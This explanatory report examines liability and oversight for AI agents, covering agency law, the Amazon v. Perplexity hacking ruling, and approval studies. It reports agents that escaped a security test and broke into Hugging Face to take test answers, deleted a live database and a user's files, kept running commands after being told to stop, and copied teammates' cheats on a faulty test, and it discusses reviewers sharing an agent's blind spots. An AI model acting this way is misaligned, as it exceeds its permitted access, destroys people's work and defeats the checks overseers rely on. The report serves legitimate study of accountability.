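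The Restatement defines a sub-agent as a *person* whom an agent appoints, so a court would probably set the software aside and consider what each of the three companies had agreed to. Those agreements also determine who is liable to the warehouse. If the consultant agreed to provide the estimate and used the third company to produce it, the consultant is liable for the third company's mistake. If the warehouse's own agent found the third company through a registry, there may be no intermediary who is liable for that mistake.

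Technical proposals take a stricter line than the law on what passes down the chain. Under *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension to a common login standard, nobody can pass on more permission than they hold. If S₀ is the set of permissions that the user gives the first agent, and S₁ and S₂ are the sets that the next two agents receive, then:

S₀ ⊇ S₁ ⊇ S₂

The service at the end of the delegation chain must validate the whole chain, and each delegator must explicitly authorise the delegation. The proposal also recommends time limits and allows a maximum chain length. Its "scope reduction" rule does not require permissions to get narrower, because an agent that passes on all its permissions still complies. The user's purpose might not be passed on with the permissions. The third company's agent could receive a valid permission to read the warehouse's temperature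 data without being told that the pallets hold chilled fish or that nothing must be allowed to spoil.

The link to a person can break at any handover. If the consultant's agent calls the third company with the consultant's own key, the third company cannot tell that a warehouse is involved. If every agent at the warehouse shares one key, the consultant can identify the company but not which agent or employee started the task. A complete chain of two-name tokens would fix both problems, but it would not show that the manager at the start of the chain had the company's permission to risk a customer's salmon. Blycha and colleagues argue that technical protocols cannot answer this kind of question.

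### Discretion without loyalty

People can give human representatives short instructions because the law supplies much of what the instructions leave out. In law, an agent owes the principal a duty of loyalty, so the agent must not take a secret benefit from a deal, help the other side or use the principal's confidential information for other purposes. The agent must also pass on facts that the principal would want to know. According to the Restatement, these duties mean that the principal need not write every prohibition into the instruction.

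AI agents need at least as much discretion. Kolt's example is an instruction to make $1 million on a retail website in a few months with a $100,000 investment. The instruction does not specify which website to use, what to sell, who to sell to or how to advertise. Kolt sees two possible ways to fill such gaps. One is a duty of loyalty adapted to AI agents. The other is training that leaves an agent uncertain about its user's goals, so that it asks more often, though an agent that asks about every gap may save its user little work.

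A user may not know whether a general assistant can handle a specialised job, or be able to tell afterwards whether it did the job well. A duty to disclose the information an agent has would be hard to apply, because researchers are still working out how to establish what that information is and whether the model reports it accurately. A much simpler rule would have been enough in the Davos case, where the price was in the negotiation and the agent could have sent it to Heyneman before accepting.

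Kolt sees limited but growing evidence that AI agents pursue their own interests. The more immediate worry is that an agent serves the company that built it, for example by using a customer's confidential information for marketing or to train new models. Christina Lee, whose work The Regulatory Review summarises, calls such companies "shadow principals". A developer can use instructions that the user never sees to make a shopping agent favour shops that share revenue with the developer. Agency law has no settled category for this influence, and Lee proposes reshaping the duty of loyalty to cover it.

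Kolt doubts that the usual remedies for misconduct by human representatives will work for AI agents. Pay and penalties have little effect on software, which has nothing to lose. They also address motivation, while many failures of AI agents come from a lack of competence. The warehouse's agent, for example, used a warming estimate meant for frozen goods, and a bonus for saved fish would not have corrected that mistake.

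Kolt's doubts about monitoring are more practical. Agents can act too fast and in too many places for people to follow, and some of their decisions, such as how to run an online shop, are hard to judge even afterwards. Other AI systems could monitor them, but those systems can fail in the same ways, and monitoring alone finds problems without preventing them. Kolt accepts, though, that AI agents can keep far more detailed records than people do.

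Deven Desai and Mark Riedl are more optimistic. According to The Regulatory Review, they argue that the technical infrastructure around AI agents already constrains them, arguably more strongly than the law constrains human agents. That is convincing for limits a computer can enforce automatically, such as a spending cap on a card, whereas a human employee with the company chequebook could ignore a spending limit. It is less convincing for the email to the organisers, where the limit depended on understanding what the user would have wanted.

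### Registering agents to a person

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, has proposed registering AI agents to an identifiable person, so that anyone who deals with an agent can find out who that person is. Kolt supports identifiers that show when an AI agent is involved in an activity. Blycha and colleagues go further, proposing an architecture that would register each AI system as a legal object tied to one or more legal persons and use software to test its acts, as they happen, against machine-readable legal terms. They list empirical validation among the open questions.

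A register would be most useful to outsiders. The Davos organisers could have looked up the agent negotiating with them and contacted the person behind it before relying on a 24,000-franc promise. The importer needs a register less, since it already knows which warehouse spoiled its fish.

Registering every agent separately would be of little use, because an orchestrator can create many sub-agents that exist for only a few minutes. It would be simpler to register the deployer once and require every agent it runs to carry the deployer's registration number. People who want to hide would not register, so the system would depend on websites and businesses turning unregistered agents away, which could lose them honest customers.

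Someone who knows who is behind an AI agent may still not know what that person allowed the agent to do. Germany's commercial register records who holds a *Prokura*, a broad statutory power to act for a business, so that trading partners can check before signing. A register of AI agents could similarly state the largest commitment each agent may make without its user's approval.

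## Permission from the websites and computers an agent enters

A warehouse manager can permit an AI agent to log in to the company's account with its electricity supplier by giving it the password. But the supplier owns the website, and if it objects to the agent's access, the manager's permission may not be enough. American courts considered this problem in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, a dispute over an agent that shops in its users' Amazon accounts.

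### Access and authorisation

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is the main American statute against hacking. It dates from the 1980s, and breaking it is a crime as well as a ground for a civil suit. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* lists what Amazon had to prove, which was that Perplexity:

1. intentionally accessed a computer,
2. without authorisation, or beyond what it was authorised to do,
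3. and so obtained information
4. from a protected computer (in practice, almost any computer on the internet),
5. causing at least $5,000 of loss within a year.

Access means entering a system, and authorisation means having permission to enter it. If a shop bans a customer and he phones a friend inside to tell her what to pick up, he lacks authorisation but has not gained access.

Wu (2026) notes in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* that before AI agents, the parties in unauthorised-access cases rarely disputed who had entered a website or computer, and argued instead about permission. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), Power ran a website that brought people's social media accounts together. Its users let it into their Facebook accounts, and it continued after Facebook told it to stop. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western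 states, held that Power needed permission from both the users and Facebook.

The Supreme Court read the statute more narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police sergeant had searched a licence-plate database in return for money, which his department's policy forbade. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to run such searches and the policy restricted only his purpose in running them.

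### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity's web browser, Comet, runs on the user's computer and has an optional agent, the Assistant. When a user asks the Assistant to find something on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers. The servers send back instructions for navigating the site, and the Assistant follows them in the user's browser. Amazon's servers therefore exchange data only with the user's computer.

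Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products could not use the store. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, Perplexity declined to label the Assistant's traffic in a way that would have let Amazon identify and block it. Amazon tried technical blocks and sent a cease-and-desist letter, then sued in November 2025, citing security risks among other things. Perplexity replied that Amazon's real concern was advertising, because AI agents "don't have eyeballs" (Country News, *Amazon loses ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools*).

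On 9 March 2026, district judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, an order that applies until the court decides the full case. She relied on *Power Ventures* and concluded that users' consent to let Perplexity into their accounts could not replace Amazon's permission, which Amazon had withdrawn. She also ordered Perplexity to destroy the data Comet had collected. The Ninth Circuit paused the order the same month while it considered Perplexity's appeal, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported.

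On 4 August the appeals court set the injunction aside. Judge Milan Smith's opinion dealt with access and did not need to decide whether Amazon's refusal counted. According to the law firm WSGR, the court first asked whether Perplexity itself communicated with Amazon's servers, and found that it did not. It then asked whether Perplexity used the Assistant as a tool to enter them. It concluded that the user enters Amazon's computers with the Assistant's help, and that Perplexity does not enter them merely by receiving screenshots and sending instructions.

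The court added that the CFAA applies to "whoever" gains access, which means a person or a company. It called the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The software therefore can't be treated as the intruder, but this doesn't establish whose tool it is. The user chose the goal and Perplexity's servers determined the clicks, so both the user and Perplexity had some claim to be using it. The deciding factor was the browser's location, which favoured treating it as the user's tool.

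*Power Ventures* remains good law. The Ninth Circuit observed that the court in that case had assumed without discussion that Power entered Facebook's computers, and had mostly analysed permission. A site owner's refusal can therefore still override a user's consent, but only once the owner has shown that the AI company itself entered its computers.

The judges also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. If Perplexity had entered illegally, the users who asked it to shop for them might have been guilty of conspiracy or of aiding a crime. California's computer-crime statute defines access more broadly than the federal one, but Amazon's claim under it failed for the same reason as the federal claim.

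### What the ruling leaves open

The decision concerns a preliminary injunction, so the court judged only whether Amazon was likely to win on the evidence so far. Amazon asked for a rehearing before eleven judges. The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026), so the August decision stands. The suit continues in the district court.

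The result could be different for agents that run on the AI company's machines and contact websites from there, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, which has used its own virtual computer since 2025. If a user gave such an agent the same shopping task as Comet, with the same account and password, the company might be the one entering Amazon's servers. The court also left open whether an AI company's control over its agent could amount to entry, and how much control that would take. This question matters more as agents make more decisions without the user.

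Amazon can still use contract law. The court said in a footnote that its decision does not stop Amazon from regulating access through its terms of service. LinkedIn succeeded this way against hiQ, a company that collected data from its public profiles. The Ninth Circuit held in 2022 that collecting public data was not unauthorised access under the CFAA. But a district court then found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with a consent judgment for $500,000 and a permanent injunction. Amazon might also bring tort claims against Perplexity, such as for interfering with its customer contracts or trespassing on its computers. The Ninth Circuit declined to rule on tort.

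The user now counts as the person who enters the site, which is an awkward position. Eric Goldman, a law professor who added comments to McCarthy's post, asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against Perplexity's customers, under the hacking statutes or otherwise. A hacking claim looks weak while the customer has a valid account, because *Van Buren* suggests that people allowed to enter a system do not become hackers by breaking a rule about its use. A contract claim is more realistic, since the customer accepted Amazon's terms and Perplexity may not have. Amazon can also close the accounts of customers who use agents in ways its terms prohibit, though Wu finds no evidence in the record that it has closed the account of any Assistant user.

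Goldman sees a general problem with relying on terms of service. People cannot check the rules of every site their software visits, and site owners tend to claim more control than they need. But owners need to keep out hostile software, and Amazon had clearly said it did not want this agent.

### Should courts presume that an agent may enter?

Wu argues that the location of the agent's software is a poor test, because more agents are moving to their providers' servers. He instead proposes a presumption that an AI company inherits the user's permission to enter when its agent follows the user's directions. A website could defeat the presumption by showing that the company used a particular visit for its own ends, for instance by gathering data for another project with the user's login.

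The proposal draws on *Van Buren* and on agency law, in which delegated authority covers acts that serve the principal's purpose. Amazon tried to block the software its customers used but did not cancel their passwords. Wu treats this as a restriction on how a customer enters, comparable to the rule about purposes that the police sergeant in *Van Buren* broke. This step is open to challenge because the Supreme Court did not settle whether a technical block of this kind counts as a closed gate. Wu also argues, on grounds of fair notice, that whether someone has committed a federal crime should not depend on which machine an agent runs on or whether the shop has objected to it, because a shopper cannot easily tell either.

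An agent that inherited permission from its user would have no more permission than the user has. An Australian user's agent allegedly broke into a booking system to get its user a place in a full fitness class. Inherited permission would not cover this, because the user had no right to break into the system either.

Amazon argued the platforms' side in its petition for a rehearing, which was not written in response to Wu. It said that site owners are entitled to guard against "rogue actions" by agents and are in the best position to do so, according to MLex (2026). It also gave the example, quoted in MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*, of a user who says only "order paper towels". Perplexity's system then chooses Amazon, logs in with the user's stored details and clicks through the secured pages. Amazon argued that because this user never chose to visit its store,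 Perplexity must be the one entering.

The example is a problem for the Ninth Circuit's reasoning because the CFAA requires intentional access, and a person who wanted paper towels from anywhere may not have intended to access Amazon in particular. Wu's test works better here. Visiting a shop is a normal part of ordering paper towels, so the agent would still be carrying out the user's task and would have the user's account rights.

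However, Wu's exception would be hard for a website to use, because the website never sees the user's instruction and usually can't see what the AI company does with the data afterwards. Wu answers that the website can examine the requests its own servers receive and obtain the rest through discovery, the exchange of evidence during a lawsuit. But the website would need some grounds for its claim before discovery. The exception would be even harder to use when an agent serves the user and its maker in the same visit, for example by steering shoppers towards stores that pay the maker a commission. The presumption would probably protect that agent.

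Wu also points out that Amazon runs an agent of its own, Buy for Me, which buys from other retailers' sites for Amazon's customers. If every website had a veto, any of those retailers could expose Amazon to liability under a hacking statute by objecting. This doesn't prove Amazon wrong about the law. Wu's case is strongest against using a hacking statute to enforce such objections, since contract law and technical blocks can deal with most unwanted shoppers without making anyone a criminal. It is weaker on Amazon's security concerns, because an agent that faithfully follows its user's instructions can still do damage.

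### When nobody gave permission

Comet's users had Amazon accounts and had asked the Assistant to shop, but nobody had permitted the agent that escaped from OpenAI's security test in July 2026 to enter Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It had found unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign that the intruder had tampered with the public models on its site.

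Five days later, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, were responsible. By its account, the models inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test and took them from its database. OpenAI later said the models had also used accounts on four other services during the incident. OpenAI shut down the prototype, which it had never meant to release.

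The Hugging Face incident gives some support to Amazon's general argument about security. The Ninth Circuit had found Amazon's evidence of security risks weak, and the law firm Bristows wonders whether the judges would have seen it differently if they had heard the case after the incident instead of in June. The incident would still have been weak evidence about Comet, because OpenAI had told its models to attack computer systems, whereas Perplexity's users ask Comet for household goods.

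Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*. Then, in August, fifteen state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records, as Stan (2026) reported in *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*. Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena under consumer protection law.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. In *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, Smalley (2026) reports that the state accuses the company of unfair competition and public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that endangers the public at large. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. California wants a court order changing OpenAI's practices, repayment of money that people and organisations lost, and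 civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices. OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

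### Offences that require intent

If an OpenAI employee had entered Hugging Face's database to copy the answers, the CFAA would clearly have applied. The table compares the actual incident with the Amazon case.

| | Comet in Amazon's store | OpenAI's models in Hugging Face's systems |
|---|---|---|
| Who entered? | The user, according to the Ninth Circuit | Arguably OpenAI, which was running the models itself |
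| Did a person intend the entry? | Yes, if the user asked for Amazon | Apparently not |
| Was there permission? | The user had an account, but Amazon had refused Perplexity | None |

Lack of permission would be the easiest element to prove against OpenAI, but a conviction also requires intent. The models' pursuit of the answers can't count as that intent, because a criminal court needs a person or company to convict, and a company's intent normally comes from the people who work for it. Wu attributes the intent to the user whose task the agent was carrying out. That works when an agent is shopping for someone, but here OpenAI was itself the user, and the task was a test that it meant to keep inside an isolated environment.

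A prosecutor could reply that OpenAI intended its models to hack, and that only the victim was different. But OpenAI was entitled to let them attack its own test targets, and intending that is different from intending to enter someone else's computers. California's allegations might strengthen the prosecutor's argument somewhat. Smalley reports that, according to the state, OpenAI ignored obvious signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped. Staff who knew this and kept the tests running would look reckless, but the CFAA requires more than recklessness for entry. One of its offences covers reckless damage, but only by someone who intentionally entered without permission.

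California's civil claims avoid much of this difficulty because they concern what people at OpenAI decided. The state says the attack was foreseeable because the company chose to test models it "knew to be dangerous" in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It could win on that basis without showing that anyone at OpenAI wanted the models to enter Hugging Face.

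## Checks that an agent skips and a human would have made

A competent night supervisor at the invented cold store would probably have asked at least five questions before touching the compressors.

| Check | What the supervisor would have asked | What happened in the run |
|---|---|---|
| Is this the right model for the case? | Does this estimate apply to chilled fish? | The orchestrator used a model that suited frozen goods |
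| Is the input valid? | What is in the room tonight? | The agent sent pallet weights and the outside temperature but never looked up the goods |
| Do the results agree? | Is the room warming as fast as predicted? | Nothing compared the estimate with a thermometer |
| Is the action reversible? | Can I still save the stock if this goes wrong? | The compressors could restart, but spoiled fish stays spoiled |
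| Does someone need to approve? | Should I ring the manager? | The system provider required no approval |

A good supervisor makes many checks out of habit, even if nobody has written them down. When an agent does the work, a check may be missed because nobody designed it in, because a person approved the step without looking, or because the agent continued despite an instruction to stop and ask. An injured party needs to know which happened, because a different person made the mistake in each case.

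### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms, lost its live database on 24 April 2026. Its founder, Jer Crane, published an account the next day, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The company was using Cursor, a coding agent, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model. The agent was working in a test copy of the software when it hit a problem with a login credential and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. It found an access key in an unrelated file and sent a single deletion request, which erased the live data within nine seconds.

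The agent assumed, without checking, that the volume belonged only to the test copy. Crane had created the key to manage web domains and did not know that it could also delete data. Railway's system deleted the volume, along with the backups that PocketOS relied on, without asking for confirmation.

Crane blames Cursor for failing to deliver the guardrails it advertised, and Railway for how it designed its keys, deletions and backups. Railway accepted part of this criticism. Its employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab explained in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that a deletion through Railway's dashboard could be undone for 48 hours, whereas a deletion through the older route that the agent used took effect immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to the older route.

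The two accounts conflict on the keys and the backups. Crane writes that every Railway key has full powers, while Abdelwahab says that narrower keys existed but that Railway had not made the choice obvious. Crane believed the backups were gone and restored a three-month-old copy. Railway says it also keeps disaster backups at another site and recovered all the data, and it confirmed the recovery to Live Science for the report *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The recovery came too late for the rental firms, which had customers arriving on Saturday morning and no record of who they were.

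When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had broken every rule it had been given. This "confession" is weak evidence because, as Live Science points out, a language model generates such text from patterns in its training data and the current conversation, and the text may be skewed towards what would please the user. In addition, one of the rules that the agent quoted prohibited only destructive *git* commands, which change the stored history of a program's code. Deleting a cloud volume is not a git command, so Cursor could argue that this rule did not apply, although the agent also quoted a general rule against guessing.

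Crane concludes that written instructions to a model are only advisory, and that the systems that carry out its actions have to enforce the limits. The incident supports this, because a 48-hour delay would have saved the data however the agent had interpreted its rules.

### Checks that nobody designed

People use agents partly to avoid watching every step. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, describe a "reduced-supervision paradox", in which an agent becomes more useful as people watch it less, but its accountability then depends more on the software around the model. People still have to decide beforehand which actions need confirmation, and repair mistakes afterwards. If the builder provides only a detailed log, the user has to do the checking when it is too late to intervene. For example, Crane could publish the exact request that deleted the database, but only after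 the agent had sent it.

Shi and DiFranzo searched 63 public documents about agents for clear descriptions of particular controls. Of the documents, 46 were research papers, and the rest ranged from technical documentation to governance frameworks.

| Control | Documents that described it clearly |
|---|---|
| How the agent gets access to tools | 40 |
| Records for monitoring the agent | 37 |
| Where a check can interrupt the agent | 6 |
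| Whether the checker is independent of the agent | 4 |
| How to recover from a wrong action | 2 |
| How an affected person can challenge an action | 1 |

The sample is not representative, because it consists of documents chosen for their technical detail. Companies may also have controls that they do not publish. But someone in the salmon importer's position, who has only public documents, would learn much more from them about what an agent can do than about what can stop it.

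Elsayed and Jones (2026), in *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, interviewed ten people who work on AI governance and surveyed 370 executives. Both authors work at Credo AI, which sells governance software. Their interviewees described tools that let employees without technical training build agents, in some companies thousands of them, with no matching growth in oversight. These agents usually run with their creator's permissions, so access checks apply to the creator rather than the person using the agent. One interviewee in healthcare explained that a colleague with no right to see patient records could see them through an agent built by someone who had that right.

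Another interviewee insisted that before an agent changes the settings on machinery, "there has to be a human validation". That rule would have covered the compressors. In the survey, 80.2% of the executives rated automatic blocks on agents that violate company policy as critical or highly critical, but Elsayed and Jones do not report how many of the executives' companies have such blocks.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) comes closer to measuring actual use. It analysed 998,481 tool calls by software that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, and 73% appeared to involve a human in some way. The true share involving a human is probably lower, because Anthropic used its own model, Claude, to classify the calls, and Claude sometimes labelled calls as involving a human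 when they did not. Humans appeared to be involved in 67% of calls on the most complex tasks, compared with 87% on the simplest.

About 8,000 actions in the sample, or 0.8%, appeared irreversible. Sending an email to a customer counts as irreversible, and it can be trivial or serious depending on the content. Anthropic has disclosed that Claude submitted a false tip about an unsolved homicide to the Philadelphia police, according to Law360's *Anthropic Says Claude Gave False Murder Tip To Philly Cops*.

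### Approval without looking

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked its user to approve each action unless the user changed the settings. In the February study, Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time, compared with over 40% for people with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its stretches of work compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to monitoring the agent and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible for programmers, who can watch the screen and test the code, but a warehouse manager who has gone home can't monitor an agent this way.

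Users who are still asked for permission grant 97% of requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the requests are probably harmless, so the high rate does not by itself prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who thought they were taking part in a general coding study. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

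An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making that check the default. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user. However, this artificial setting does not easily explain the decline from 17% to 5%, because the setting was the same throughout the session.

Many users switch off permission requests in advance. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule that let certain commands run without a request, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. These users made a decision, but before they knew what the agent would propose.

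Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user had not asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users had chosen their own settings and a model graded the harm. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

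### When the agent goes on anyway

Crane cites a case from December 2025 in which a user told a Cursor agent "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING". The agent acknowledged the instruction and then ran more commands. A member of Cursor's team publicly acknowledged a critical bug in the feature that should have restrained the agent.

*Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Claude Code deleted about 48,000 files in 103 seconds, although its user had told it to change only a test copy. The agent misjudged where the test copy ended because of a link between folders. It apologised afterwards, according to *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026). The agent may well have been trying to obey, but an instruction to stay inside a folder only works if the agent knows where the folder ends.

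Cross also reports that in November, Claude deleted law professor William Baude's syllabus and a year of lecture notes when asked to renumber pages. Baude recovered them because Dropbox had kept earlier versions that Claude could not reach.

These incidents do not show how often agents ignore instructions. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, measured this in 17 controlled experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents received programming problems with one faulty automatic test, which correct code would fail. Their instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the fault.

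Among agents that worked alone, 7% broke the rule. Vaid then let agents see a shared record of their teammates' work, and 94% of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted cheated too. Among agents that had seen no teammate's work, 30 of 68 cheated when told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, compared with 4 of 68 when not told this. A deployer who tells an agent what will pass may therefore unintentionally make it less likely to follow its other instructions.

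These figures come from one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and results varied greatly between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid had planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the rates may not apply to other kinds of work.

### Can one agent check another?

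In one of the experiments, Vaid had an AI reviewer read the submitted code. This protected the results well but did much less to stop other agents from following a bad example. The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record also cheated, even though nearly all the cheats were labelled "rejected".

Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating. In one set-up, 61 of 80 agents copied a cheat when nobody objected, compared with 12 after one warning and 2 after two. But when the record marked the cheat as accepted, 82% cheated despite a warning. Cheating also carried over to new problems in the same conversation, though this largely stopped when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. A deployer could therefore hide rejected work from other agents and start a fresh agent for each job.

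To see how much a reviewer can add, take again the run of 20 independent steps, which succeeds about 67% of the time. Suppose a check after each step catches 80% of the errors in time to correct them. The failure rate per step falls from 2% to 0.4%, and the chance of success becomes:

0.996²⁰ ≈ 0.92

Now suppose that half of the agent's errors come from something the reviewer also gets wrong, such as a misleading document that both rely on. The reviewer catches none of these and 80% of the rest, which makes 40% overall. The failure rate per step is then 1.2%:

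0.988²⁰ ≈ 0.79

A second reviewer with the same blind spot raises this only to 81%. If the two reviewers and the agent had no blind spot in common, the second reviewer would have raised it from 92% to 98%. Testing can miss the problem because a reviewer might catch 80% of the errors that testers plant but only 40% of those the agent makes.

Vaid's reviewer performed well on cheats that were visible in the code, but this is little evidence that a reviewer would catch mistakes it shares with the agent. In the cold store, a second language model given only the words "six hours" would have had no more reason to object than the first. In the radiology experiment, one misleading report could lead many of the 34 models to the same wrong answer.

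People can also miss the same dangers that software misses. Anthropic's figures imply that its testers refused 137 of the 937 dangerous commands that the automated check blocked (about 15%), but only 6 of the 116 that it let through (about 5%). The commands that the software missed were evidently harder for people to recognise too, and adding the testers to the automated check would have raised the total caught from 937 to just 943. For the salmon, a thermometer in the room would have been a better second check than another language model, because its reading does not depend on the warming estimate.

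### The reviewer who takes the blame

A company can put a person in charge of approving an agent's actions without giving that person much control over them. In her 2019 article *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish warns that the human nearest an automated system can absorb the blame and so protect the system and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

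In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors did not charge Uber. The safety driver, who had been streaming a television programme, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The driver was at fault, but federal investigators also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and for doing too little to counter people's tendency to stop paying attention when automation usually works.

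In a civil case over the salmon, a click on "approve" by the manager could count as permission for an act that the original instruction did not cover. It would also let the firm that built the agent argue that its customer's own decision caused the loss. Because of vicarious liability, this would probably shift the loss from the builder to the warehouse company, not to the manager. This argument is much weaker if the request showed only a technical command, because a person who cannot tell what a command will do has hardly agreed to its consequences. A court applying the standard of care in negligence might still ask why the manager approved it.

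Human review can work, despite Elish's worry, if the reviewer has enough time, the right information and real power to refuse. Shi and DiFranzo argue that a person who receives the wrong evidence or arrives after the action is not a meaningful control. They would put checks before actions that are hard to reverse, are very uncertain or affect outsiders. They do not recommend more approvals in general, because people who face constant requests start approving them out of habit.

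Anthropic's data partly support this. The same users who refuse only 3% of individual commands reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. Some of them surely want a different approach and haven't spotted a danger, but they are at least reading the plan. In the warehouse case, the manager would have learned from a real review on Friday that the plan stopped the cooling for six hours, and that the estimate assumed frozen goods but the room held chilled salmon. The manager would also have needed to be able to refuse the plan without having to answer for a higher electricity bill on Monday.

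European data protection law can treat a decision as automated even when a human formally makes it. The GDPR restricts decisions about individuals that rest solely on automated processing and affect them significantly. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that an automated credit score can itself be such a decision when a lender draws strongly on it, even if a bank employee formally refuses the loan. The rule protects only individuals, so it would not help an importer that trades as a company.

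### Oversight duties in the EU and Singapore

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output, and to stop the system in a safe state, which for a cold store would mean leaving the cooling on. Under Article 26, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

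These duties match much of what the reply to Elish recommends. They do not require a person to approve every action. Anthropic argues that such a requirement would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but its later experiment with the paid testers supports it.

The duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that an amending regulation, the AI Omnibus, entered into force six days before that date. According to the leasing federation Leaseurope, the duties will now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and on 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products.

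Many agents will remain outside these rules even then. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists recruitment, credit scoring, exam marking and safety components in critical infrastructure among the high-risk uses. A coding agent at a company like PocketOS would not normally count as high-risk, and an agent that saves electricity in a private warehouse probably would not either.

Singapore's approach is voluntary and covers more kinds of AI. Its Model AI Governance Framework (second edition, 2020) bases the level of human oversight on the likelihood and severity of harm. At the strictest level, a person must approve each decision. At the middle level, a person monitors the system and can step in. At the lowest level, the system runs without human involvement. A 2026 framework for agents applies the same idea within a run. Under it, organisations should set checkpoints that require human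 approval, for example before high-stakes or irreversible actions.

An agent running a cold store could forecast power prices on its own and adjust the temperature slightly under monitoring, but would need approval to stop the cooling for hours. Grading each type of action in advance is not quite enough, because six hours without cooling is harmless if the room is empty. The agent would have to check what is in the room before deciding whether to ask for approval.

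## Responsibility for updated and retired model versions

One of the cold store's two models was an old version that somebody could have replaced before the run. It is harder to determine who should have replaced it than with ordinary software, because a company that calls a model over the internet has no copy and uses whatever the supplier is running under that name that day.

### Pinned versions, aliases and notice

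A model is active while its developer supports it. A deprecated model still runs, but its developer plans to withdraw it. Requests to a retired model normally fail.

Customers can request a model by pinned version or by alias. A pinned version is a fixed release, often with a date in its name, such as claude-opus-4-5-20251101. An alias is a name that the supplier can redirect to another model. Google Cloud's *model versions* describes aliases that move automatically to each new stable model. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company redirected its alias chat-latest on 24 November 2026 and will keep updating it. The changelog recommends other models for business software.

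Suppliers differ in how much notice they give before retiring a model. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days for publicly released models. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models and three for specialised variants, but preview models may get only about two weeks. Safety or compliance concerns can shorten all of these periods. Google announces withdrawals in its release notes, which Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* reproduces up to December 2026.

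| Model | Notice | Withdrawal | Days | What happens to requests afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 September 2026 | 30 November 2026 | 61 | They fail |
| GPT-5 | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | 183 | They fail |
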